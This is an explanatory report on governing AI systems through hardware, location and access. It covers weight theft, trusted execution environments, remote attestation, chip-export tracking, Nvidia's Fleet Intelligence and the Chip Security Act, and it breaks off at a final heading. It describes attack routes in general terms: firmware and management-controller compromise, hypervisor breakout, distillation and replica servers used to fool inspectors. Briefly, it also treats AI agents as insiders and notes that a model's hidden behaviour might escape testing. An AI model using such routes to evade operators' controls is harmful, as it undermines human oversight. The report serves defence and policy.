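# Physical hardware, location and access as a basis for controlling AI systems

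## What does it mean for an AI system to run on a particular machine?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that run on physical machines. These machines consist of processors, memory and cables, and they have a location, an owner and a source of electricity. Control through hardware, location and access means using these facts to govern what an AI system does and who can use it. A government may want to know which country a chip is in. A company may want to keep a model's files inside one building, and a customer may want proof that the operator of a rented server cannot read the customer's data. All of these aims depend on who can reach the machine and what they can do once they reach it.

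Most of the ideas here come from computer security, and many are older than today's AI models, but how they apply to AI is less settled. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that established standards for securing AI data centres do not yet exist. Part of the difficulty is that "the machine" is a stack of layers, and different people may control different layers.

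### The layers of a machine

The model weights are at the top. They are the file of numbers that training produces and that encodes what the model can do. Anyone who can read the file can copy it. The research organisation RAND (2024) concluded that whoever obtains the weights needs only two more things to use the model without restriction or monitoring. One is computing power to run it, which RAND then estimated to cost under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). The other is the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, which a thief might infer from the weights themselves. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that weights form a single digital artifact, while insights about how to build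 models generally do not. Weights are therefore easier to secure than those insights, which spread across code, documents and people's heads.

A model can be used only when a serving program loads its weights into memory, takes in requests and returns replies. Whoever controls the serving program writes the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, sees what users type, and can swap the weights for others. In a large service, part of this work happens at a gateway in front of the serving program. In the architecture that Guo and Tomlinson describe, the operator uses this gateway to filter content, limit how much each user can request, and log prompts and replies. Because these safeguards are separate from the weights, a person who runs a copy elsewhere can leave them out.

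The operating system runs beneath the serving program and divides the processor, memory and disks among programs. The system's administrator can ordinarily copy the weights from the disk, read the serving program's memory and end the program with one command.

In a data centre, the operating system often runs inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical server among several virtual machines. Whoever controls the hypervisor can pause or delete a virtual machine and, unless special hardware prevents it, read its memory. Cloud tenants cannot inspect the hypervisor in return, as Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues note in *Proof of Cloud* (2025). Guo and Tomlinson also warn of breakout attacks, in which an attacker escapes from a virtual machine into the host server or into memory next to the attacker's own.

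Firmware, the low-level software that controls a particular device, starts the machine before any operating system loads. Someone who plants code in the firmware can tamper with everything that starts afterwards, and reinstalling the operating system does not remove the code. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of LoJax, malware that researchers discovered in August 2018. It survived reinstallation, and standard virus scans did not detect it. After such an attack, a cloud operator often has to rebuild or replace servers one by one, which can take weeks.

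Servers commonly have a second, small computer on the main circuit board, called the baseboard management controller (BMC). An administrator can use it to switch the server on and off, change start-up settings and install firmware over a separate management network. The US National Security Agency, NSA (2023), warned that the BMC runs independently of the server's operating system and keeps its capabilities even when the server is shut down. An intruder who controls it can disable security features and manipulate data on any attached disk. An administrator in another city can command the BMC even though it lies well below the operating system, which shows that depth in the stack is different from physical distance.

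On the circuit board, the main processor exchanges data with memory and with accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs). Someone with physical access to the board can tap those connections or remove an accelerator. Encryption limits what a tap reveals. But *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of Nvidia's protections for GPUs, explains that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's own memory while the GPU works on them. That memory is in the same package as the GPU, and probing it carries a high risk of ruining the chip.

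It is often better to think of a large model as running on a rack than on a server. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. The accelerators that Gu and colleagues tested hold 80 gigabytes each, and their server has eight. The weights alone would fill 25 of these accelerators, so the model would need at least four servers. Each reply would depend on the cables between those servers, and someone could interrupt the whole model by unplugging the right cable, without touching a processor.

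The last layer is the building, including its locks, cooling and power supply. Its operator can stop everything running inside at once. Guo and Tomlinson mention attacks on power and cooling systems as a way to deny service, but leave the security of the building to a separate project. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), by contrast, proposes purpose-built sites to protect trained models from the most advanced state attackers, partly by using network links that carry data in only one direction.

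Control of any layer of the stack is enough to stop a system, but reading or changing the system becomes harder near the bottom. A landlord who cuts a building's electricity halts every program running there but cannot edit any of them that way. Chip makers have deliberately widened this difference with trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor whose memory is encrypted against the rest of the machine's software. Someone who controls the hypervisor should see only encrypted data when looking into a TEE, but can still switch the system off. Gu and colleagues state that this kind of protection does not cover availability, and that an adversary who controls the host can deny service at will.

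A claim of control also needs a hardware boundary, which specifies the physical components that the claim covers. The accelerators running a model may be in one building, while the logs of users' prompts and the database of company documents that the system consults before answering are elsewhere.

### Four things that "control" can mean

Physical access is the ability to touch, open, move or unplug a machine. Administrative access is the ability to command its software, in person or over a network. Legal ownership means holding title, and the chips, the weights and the users' data may well have three different owners. Authority is what a person or program is permitted to do, which is distinct from what they are able to do.

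In ordinary work, different people can hold physical access to a machine, the password for it, ownership of it and authority to work on it. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in dense AI clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, which gives technicians regular reason to open the racks. A technician who replaces a dead accelerator has physical access to the machine but may not have the password. The company's system administrator, working from home, has the password but may never have seen the building. A finance company that leases out the servers may own them but have neither physical access nor a password. The technician may be authorized to work on only the faulty part, although nothing physical prevents them from handling others.

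The difference between being authorised to do something and being able to do it matters most for privileged operations, which an organisation withholds from ordinary users. Examples include replacing firmware, reading the weights and switching off a safeguard. Insiders are dangerous because they already have the ability. Guo and Tomlinson include employees, contractors and administrators who abuse their access. They also include AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as a command line or an account and so have some administrative access of their own.

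A dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, depended on these distinctions. It began over authority, when the department wanted contract terms that would let it use AI for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it objects to the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In court, the argument moved to ability. Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* reports the department's argument that Anthropic could try to disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour before or during military operations. AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon’s claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reports Anthropic's answer that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is running in classified military networks. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI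 tools during war* (2026) adds the company's statements that its staff cannot log in to the department's systems or see what military users type, and that it can supply updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider.

These statements come from a party to a lawsuit rather than an inspector. If they are accurate, the developer has neither physical nor administrative access to the copy of the model in use. The department's worry about changes made beforehand is harder to answer by pointing to this lack of access, because a developer has full access to its own weights until it hands them over. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. Whether testing would expose a deliberately hidden behaviour depends on the model, not on who possesses the hardware.

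### One model in three settings

Suppose a developer licenses a small model with 8 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the file takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a well-equipped laptop. One customer runs it on a laptop. Another loads it onto a GPU rented from a cloud company, and a third sends requests over the internet to the developer's own data centre.

| | User's laptop | Rented cloud GPU | Developer's own data centre |
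|---|---|---|---|
| Who can copy the weights? | The user, whatever the licence says | The customer; also the cloud operator, unless a TEE prevents it | The developer's administrators; the user never holds the file |
| Who can change the instructions? | The user | The customer; also the cloud operator, unless a TEE prevents it | The developer; the user can only add requests |
| Who can cut the power? | The user | The cloud operator; the customer can shut down only the rented machine | The developer's site staff |
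| Who can see the data? | The user, if the software sends nothing out | The customer; also the cloud operator, unless a TEE prevents it | The developer, and each user for that user's own requests |

On the laptop, one person has both physical and administrative access, and the developer has only a legal claim. In the developer's data centre, the developer has both kinds of access, and the user depends on its promises about data. Even there, a user can act against the model's owner. Guo and Tomlinson describe distillation attacks, in which someone sends a model many queries and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers, without access to the weights.

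The rented GPU is the most awkward case because the parties involved have reason to distrust one another. Guo and Tomlinson call this a three-way "trust dilemma". Users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights protected, and the operator has to guard the data centre against malicious code that tenants bring in. Tenants can also harm each other. If the operator does not properly clear a GPU's memory between jobs, the next customer may find remnants of the previous customer's data. The columns can also overlap in practice, because when a developer runs its service on a cloud company's machines, the operator's powers in the middle column apply to the developer.

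### The cryptography that later sections use

A customer who cannot visit the data centre has to rely on what its machines report, and a dishonest operator could make an ordinary program report anything. Five cryptographic tools make such reports harder to fake.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character changes the hash. Security engineers use "measurement" to mean taking the hash of firmware or software before it runs. Servers often store the resulting hashes in a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that records what the machine loaded at start-up and can sign that record.

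A key pair consists of two linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner gives to anyone who asks. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The owner uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can then check that the private key's holder signed it and that nobody has altered it since. In the GPUs that Gu and colleagues examined, a small security processor checks Nvidia's signature on certain firmware before letting that firmware start. A technician with physical access to the machine can try to load altered firmware but cannot sign it without Nvidia's private key.

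A public key is only a number, so a checker needs some reason to believe that it belongs to a real chip and not to a program imitating one. A certificate is a signed statement, from someone the checker already trusts, that a given public key belongs to a given person or device. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each of these GPUs during manufacture, and Intel issues certificates that tie keys to individual processors. The chain of trust starts with a component whose statements the checker accepts without further proof. This component is called the root of trust, and it usually holds a secret key.

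An operator could hide tampering by resending an old report. If it saved a signed report on Monday and tampered with the software on Tuesday, it could send Monday's report again, and the signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the checker first sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the machine has to include in what it signs. Monday's report contains the old number, so the checker rejects it. Intel's reports for protected virtual machines have a 64-byte field that often carries the nonce.

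Hardware can combine these tools to produce a signed statement of which hardware and software are running, a procedure called remote attestation. The whole procedure depends on the private key staying inside the chip. The certificate ties that key to a processor, but Rezabek and colleagues point out that standard attestation reports carry no evidence of where the processor is.

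## How is the location of AI hardware declared, and who requires it?

A chip's signed report contains no evidence of where the chip is, so most knowledge about the location of AI hardware comes from declarations by its owner, operator or seller. Whether others should believe a declaration depends on who made it, who could have falsified it, and what would contradict it if it were false.

### Forms of declaration

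The simplest declaration is an asset inventory, a list of machines with their serial numbers and rack positions. The data centre operator compiles it, and anyone who can edit the list can falsify it. A physical count would expose a false entry, and a comparison with the seller's shipping records might. Governments often have few records to check the inventory against. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes this problem for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls. Its licence applications and export filings show how many chips a customer has received over time, but not how many are in the building today. General US record-keeping rules do not require owners to keep inventory logs. BIS does require such logs, with a report twice a year, from Data Center Validated End Users,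 a class of foreign data centres it has approved in advance.

Cloud customers usually rely on a region label. A customer chooses "Frankfurt" or "Singapore" from a menu, and the provider commits to running the rented machine there. The provider is best placed to falsify the label, since the customer sees only a virtual machine. A false label could be exposed by an auditor's visit or by a reply that arrives too quickly to have come from the stated city. Even a true label may not cover where backups and logs are stored.

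In NIST's work on trusted geolocation in the cloud, an administrator declares each server's location in a tag, giving for example its country and data centre, and stores a hash of the tag in the server's security chip, the TPM. When the server starts, the TPM includes that hash in the record it signs. A checking service compares the hash with its own list of tags, and the cloud's management software then sends a customer's work only to servers with the right tag. This stops a remote intruder from quietly relabelling a server, but the administrator can still write a false tag. A TPM also cannot sense where it is, so if someone moves the server across a border, the TPM will go on signing the old tag until an inspection or an independent measurement exposes the move.

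A platform certificate is a signed list of a machine's components and their serial numbers, tied to the identity of the machine's TPM. The manufacturer can sign one when the server leaves the factory, and the owner can sign a new one, or a supplement, after replacing parts. At start-up, software compares the list with the components the machine reports, so a technician who swaps an accelerator for a cheaper one creates a mismatch. An owner-signed certificate protects the owner against technicians and suppliers, but it gives a regulator much less protection against the owner, who controls both the list and the machine. Adding an address to the certificate would not change this, because the signature would prove only that the owner claimed the machine was there.

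Exported chips have the longest paper trail, which includes the export licence, the customs filing, the invoice, the buyer's statement of intended use, the carrier's waybill and the warehouse's receiving report. Several companies write these documents, so a false quantity or address in one may conflict with another. A smuggler who controls several of the companies can make all the documents match. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low and expect them to work mainly against actors of low to moderate sophistication.

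The sales network adds to the difficulty. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many pass through server builders, a few large distributors and numerous small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald think following every chip through this network would not be feasible. Once a distributor or reseller has sold the chips on, Nvidia and the server builders are liable for diversion only if they knew that the reseller intended it. However, BIS requires exporters to ask questions when they see warning signs, and forbids them to avoid learning the answers.

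### What an AI system can learn about its own machine

An AI system may give the wrong answer when asked where it is running. A model without tools can answer only from its training and the text it receives. If its instructions state that it runs in a data centre in Finland, it can repeat this, but whoever controls the serving program could have typed any country. Its training data may also include facts about its developer's usual cloud provider, and a stolen copy of the model may still name that provider when it runs elsewhere.

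An agent with a command line can get a list of devices from the operating system, which may show eight accelerators with their memory sizes, serial numbers and driver versions. On a rented machine, it can usually query the provider's metadata service, an internal address that gives each virtual machine its region, type and identifier. It can also look up its own internet address in a public database that matches addresses to countries.

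All of this information passes through layers that someone else controls. The hypervisor determines which devices the operating system sees, and it can present one physical GPU as several smaller ones or report a false processor name. An operator can run a program that imitates the metadata service. If traffic leaves through a relay in another country, the address database will show that country. The agent could try to identify its hardware by timing a calculation, because a slow chip cannot match the speed of a fast one, but the hypervisor can also control the clock that the agent uses.

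Some cloud providers sign the metadata that includes a machine's region, so a checker can confirm that the provider issued it and a tenant did not forge it. The region is still the provider's own claim, and a tenant could reuse the signed metadata on another machine unless it includes a fresh nonce from the checker.

A distant reader has weaker evidence than the agent, because the agent can read the device list and the reader gets only the agent's report of it. The hardware doesn't sign that report, and anyone who controls the serving program can change it before it reaches the reader. The model may also be mistaken. The report can still be a useful lead, for example when an agent finds four accelerators where the inventory lists eight, but proof requires a statement signed by the hardware or an in-person inspection.

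### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The US government obtains declarations about chips abroad mainly through export licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to each of two Gulf companies, Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. It made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", as Pietsch reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025).

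A year later, the manufacturer was also demanding declarations. In December 2025 Nvidia announced a monitoring service, later named Fleet Intelligence. In *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*, Nvidia presented it as an optional tool for keeping GPUs healthy and busy. The customer installs a small program on each server, which sends data on power use, temperature, errors and configuration to Nvidia's cloud service. The program can read this data but cannot change how a GPU works. It is open source, so customers can check what it collects.

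The service became generally available in May 2026. According to Nvidia's technical account, it checks a chip's integrity by remote attestation. The GPU sends signed measurements of its firmware and configuration to Nvidia, which compares them with the expected values. The check runs daily or on request and returns a pass or a fail.

The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones", which Nvidia describes as groups of machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. By that description, a zone reflects how the customer enrolled a machine, not a measurement of where it is. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is also developing a way to estimate location from communication delays between chips and its own servers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not specified how it will verify location during audits.

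The signed check also leaves out Nvidia's older Hopper chips. Fleet Intelligence monitors the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, the chips in a US prosecution over $160 million in exports and attempted exports. The case is listed, with others, in a letter to Nvidia that the Senate Banking Committee published.

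On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some customers. Certain cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing, often called neoclouds, will have to use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where they are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified at a public Senate hearing on the company's compliance with export controls. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalty for providers that refuse.

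Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That coverage is still small. The two Gulf approvals alone allowed up to 70,000 GPUs, and *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaign page supporting chip-tracking legislation, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Smugglers also have no reason to enrol their chips.

The requirement can still help people notice missing chips. Suppose a neocloud buys 5,000 GPUs and only 4,200 report to the service. The other 800 may be in storage or awaiting repair, or someone may have sold them. An auditor would know to ask about them only if somebody compared the reports with the sales records.

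### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make this kind of checking a legal duty. Its sponsors are US Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). This version would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that are exported from the United States or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether chips have been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary names. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

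The text accepts several kinds of mechanism, and most of them need no new technology:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the site approved for the chips.
- Periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable.
- Timed signals ("pings") to a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, which can limit how far away a chip is because no reply travels faster than light.
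- Any other mechanism that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

"Attestation" in this list means a company's formal statement, not remote attestation by hardware. The company must certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. A US cloud company running its own data centre in Malaysia could plausibly meet this requirement, but a distributor that sells chips and ships them to buyers could not.

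An earlier wording, which Avellar and Grunewald quote, called for "mechanisms that implement location verification". The June text instead calls for verifying whether diversion has occurred, which makes it easier to rely on inspections and company statements. It also allows but does not require the Secretary to keep a record of each chip's location and current user. Without such a record, an inspector may not know which chips should be at a site.

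The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law:

| Time after enactment | Duty of the Secretary of Commerce |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism on exported chips |
| 2 years, then annually for three years | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | May require the stronger mechanisms |

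Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the Act's deadlines are too long. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, compared the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 with the original of May 2025. The deadline for the main requirement had moved from 180 days to one year, and the deadline for the first assessment from one year to two. Stronger mechanisms might therefore not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. The deadlines are upper limits, so the Commerce Department could act sooner.

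The text weakened in another way between March and June. The March version that Rehman quotes requires a final rule under which companies must tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. In the June version, the final rule "may include" that duty. This matters a great deal for timed signals, because a smuggled chip is likely to stop responding, and a missing response is useful only if someone has to report it.

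The bill had gained support in Congress but was not yet law in early December 2026. The Senate's version of the defence bill already included it in November. The Trump administration had by then engaged with lawmakers on a group of three chip bills without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. On 4 December, Maggie Eastland reported in *Business Standard* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the Act to the final defence package, with minimal changes to its text. The package still had to pass, though Congress has passed one every year for the last half century.

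### Is tracking feasible, and is it a backdoor?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

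Foster's recollection is weak evidence on its own, since he sponsors the bill and was describing a private conversation, but other evidence supports it. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of timed location checks has already worked on H100 chips, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing the technology. A working prototype does not show that the method will withstand smugglers or work across hundreds of thousands of chips, so calling it "untested" is still partly fair. Calling the whole bill "infeasible" is harder to defend, because a data centre with no outside network connection could comply through audits or company attestations, even though it could not answer pings, as trade associations have pointed out.

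The other main objection is that a chip that reports its location might contain a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to gain access. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied the allegation. It also opposes any requirement for a kill switch, a feature for disabling a chip remotely without its user's consent, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). When it announced its monitoring service in December, it repeated that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

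A buyer cannot easily verify that denial. Publishing the monitoring program's source code lets customers check what the program does, but not what the chip's circuits or firmware do. Any manufacturer would find it very hard to prove that a complex chip has no hidden function.

In reply, supporters of the bill point to its text, which the Action Fund says explicitly forbids kill switches. The clause in the June version is narrower. Under it, nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a chip work only in certain places). A similar clause covers location checks that would need physical changes to the hardware. These clauses mean that the Act does not require such features, but they do not prohibit manufacturers from building them. Foster has also said that he intends to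 propose a stricter law, separate from the present bill, that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate and to prove it before connecting. That would be much closer to what Chinese regulators say they fear.

The Action Fund also replies that the software for timed signals would be transparent, would have no access to the chip's work, and would stay under the owner's control. This is a reasonable answer to an honest owner who fears spying. The central difficulty is that an owner who controls the software can switch it off before selling the chip to a smuggler. Taking that control away would make tracking more reliable, but it would also give owners more reason to suspect a backdoor. Owner-controlled tracking can avoid this trade-off only to the extent that someone notices when a chip stops reporting and investigates.

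### Inspections, announced and unannounced

Checking a company's records of its chips may require a site visit. In Avellar and Grunewald's proposed procedure, the company first sends the inspectors its export licence, its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will guide them. At the site, the inspectors compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with those records, take photographs marked with the time and place, and write a report on any discrepancy.

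A small random sample can be effective against large-scale diversion. If one server in ten is a fake and the inspectors test 30 at random, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only one in a hundred is a fake, the chance falls to about 26%. Both figures assume that the inspectors choose the servers themselves and can recognise a fake.

Inspectors may mistake fake hardware for real hardware. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the equipment had already gone to China, and replica servers that did not work stood in for it, complete with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during the inspection.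 An inspector who only reads stickers could pass such a site. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the guides' identities, examining labels for tampering and making sure that the equipment runs. The most reliable test would be to switch on a chip and request a signed attestation, which a replica could not produce because it lacks the key.

Rehman's main criticism of the bill is that it accepts "periodic" audits, and a company that knows the date can remove evidence before the inspectors arrive. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. "Periodic" does not rule out surprise inspections, and the Commerce Department could require them in its regulations, but the June definition does not oblige it to. Avellar and Grunewald would allow both announced and surprise inspections, and choose between them according to the risk and the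 company's record. Surprise inspections would make it harder to bring in replicas for the day, but would do little against replicas kept permanently in the racks, which inspectors can detect only by testing the machines.

Cost is likely to limit visits of either kind. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would add work for about ten full-time BIS employees, at a total cost of $12 million over 2026–2031. The estimate covers writing regulations, processing licences, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. It does not mention staff to inspect foreign data centres, so exporters or outside auditors would probably have to do many of the inspections. BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

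Avellar and Grunewald suggest two cheaper substitutes. In a video walkthrough, an auditor directs a staff member around the building by live video and makes unpredictable requests, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. This makes it harder, though not impossible, to use a recording or an AI-generated feed. In a random return request, BIS picks a serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A chip already in another country would be hard to bring back in time. Data centres already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. Return requests would need a registry of chips and their owners, which the June text leaves optional.

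All of these methods start from a list of places and chips that someone has declared, so they can miss anything left off it. In Iraq in the late 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated its inspections on declared nuclear facilities and failed to detect a secret weapons programme. The agency later began to use a much wider range of information about each country. For AI chips, comparable information might include sales records and company ownership, which can point inspectors to an undeclared data centre.

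## How can a distant party check which hardware and software are running?

In remote attestation, a party requests a signed report from a server, which relies on a record it builds while starting up. The procedure is the same for an inspector standing in front of the server and a customer on another continent.

### Measured boot

A server starts in stages. A small piece of firmware loads a larger one, which loads the operating system, which loads the drivers and finally the serving program. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the TPM. No earlier stage measures the first one, so the checker has to trust it.

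The TPM keeps the hashes in a small set of registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only ask the TPM to update the register by this rule:

new value = hash(old value joined to the measurement)

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, uses the term "folding hash function" for this operation in *YANG-CHARRA for TPMs* (2022). The register stays the same length however many components the machine loads, and its final value depends on all of them and their order.

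A toy version uses three-digit numbers and replaces the hash with arithmetic. Each step multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement, and keeps the last three digits. The register starts at 000. In the right-hand columns, someone has altered the GPU driver, so its measurement is 608 instead of 890.

| Component | Normal measurement | Register afterwards | Measurement with altered driver | Register afterwards |
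|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Operating system | 135 | 019 | 135 | 019 |
| GPU driver | 890 | 023 | 608 | 741 |
| Serving program | 256 | 417 | 256 | 443 |

The checker expects 417 and receives 443, so the check fails. The serving program is unchanged, but the register's value also depends on the altered driver that loaded before it. The value depends on loading order too, so loading the original driver before the operating system would give 127.

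To find out what changed, the checker also asks for a log of the individual measurements and repeats the calculation. An unaltered log lists a driver with the unknown measurement 608. If an attacker changes that measurement to 890, the calculation gives 417 instead of the 443 that the TPM signed, so the log needs no separate protection.

The altered driver cannot erase its own measurement, because the operating system recorded it before the driver ran, but it could try to correct the register afterwards. This is easy in the toy version, where loading a last component with measurement 230 instead of 256 returns the register to 417. A real hash function prevents this. With SHA-256, a common choice, the best known attack is to try inputs at random, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

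A failed check may have a harmless cause, because a routine driver update changes the register just as an attack does. Someone therefore has to keep the list of expected values up to date. IETF's *Network Device Attestation Workflow* (2019) assigns that job to whoever is responsible for the software, often the manufacturer.

### One exchange, step by step

The TPM's record becomes useful to a distant party through a short exchange:

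1. The checker sends a nonce, the fresh random number that stops the machine from reusing an old report.
2. The hardware puts the nonce and the register values into a report and signs it with its attestation key.
3. The checker verifies the signature and follows the certificates, one by one, from that key to the manufacturer's root certificate. It also asks the manufacturer's online service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
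4. The checker confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the expected values.
5. If everything matches, the checker passes the result to the person or program that has to decide whether to trust the machine.

The last step is often to release a secret. A developer can send encrypted model weights to a rented server and withhold the decryption key until the server passes the check. A server with altered software fails the check and cannot decrypt the weights. The same routine works for other equipment in a data centre. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay) describes a version for network devices.

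Many customers will leave steps 3 and 4 to a specialised verification service, which they then also have to trust. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in these services. Each type of hardware has its own report format, so the service needs a separate plug-in for each one. Every plug-in has to read data that an attacker may have written, and a bug in one can compromise the results for all the others. *TrustMee* proposes that each report name the code needed to check it. The service runs that code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and includes the code's hash in its result, so the customer can decide whether to trust the checking code too.

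This makes the checking safer, but it does not help if the hardware signs false measurements. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues assume that nobody can make it do so.

### Why an AI server needs two reports

A physical TPM's measurements cover the whole server, including the hypervisor. A cloud customer usually rents only a virtual machine and would prefer not to trust the hypervisor. Processor makers therefore offer confidential virtual machines, which are TEEs large enough to hold an entire operating system. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

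TDX measures the virtual machine when the hypervisor creates it, then provides four registers that work much like a TPM's. Rezabek and colleagues match these registers to the TPM's, with one covering the virtual firmware's settings, another the operating system's core, and a third applications. AMD's report covers only the launch, so evidence about software that loads later must come from another source.

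The TDX report has to pass through the hypervisor, which the customer does not trust. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) explains how Intel detects tampering. The processor attaches an authentication code to the measurements, and the hypervisor carries them to the quoting enclave, a small protected program from Intel. The enclave checks the code and signs the report only if nobody has altered the measurements on the way.

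None of this covers the GPU, which does most of the computation. Nvidia added a confidential mode to its GPUs with the Hopper generation. In this mode, the GPU sets aside most of its memory as a protected region and blocks the host server from reading it. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU's control processor agree on a shared secret, from which the encryption keys are derived. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100, each for a particular type and direction of traffic.

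The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the virtual machine encrypts the data and places it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can access. The GPU copies the data and decrypts it inside its protected region. Results return the same way. Both sides also keep a counter so that the GPU rejects an old message if an attacker resends it.

The GPU produces its own signed report, with 64 records of its firmware and configuration. Five certificates link the signing key to Nvidia. The checker fetches some of these through the driver, which an attacker may control, so it replaces the root certificate with a copy it already holds. It then downloads Nvidia's expected values for that version of the driver and firmware, and compares them with the report.

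Intel (2026) warns that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE and recommends checking the processor's and GPU's reports together. Its verification service, Intel Trust Authority, checks the processor's report itself and forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia. It then issues one combined result, which can cover up to eight GPUs. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel issues no result. Customers can have the GPU check run locally, but it still gets its expected values and certificate checks from Nvidia, so in practice a distant party has to trust both manufacturers.

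The altered driver from the toy example shows why the distant party needs both reports. The driver runs on the processor, inside the virtual machine, while the GPU's records cover the GPU's own firmware and configuration. An attacker who changed only the driver's code and kept its version number might therefore pass the GPU check. The virtual machine's report would show the change if the machine's start-up software measures the driver.

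### What is inside the boundary?

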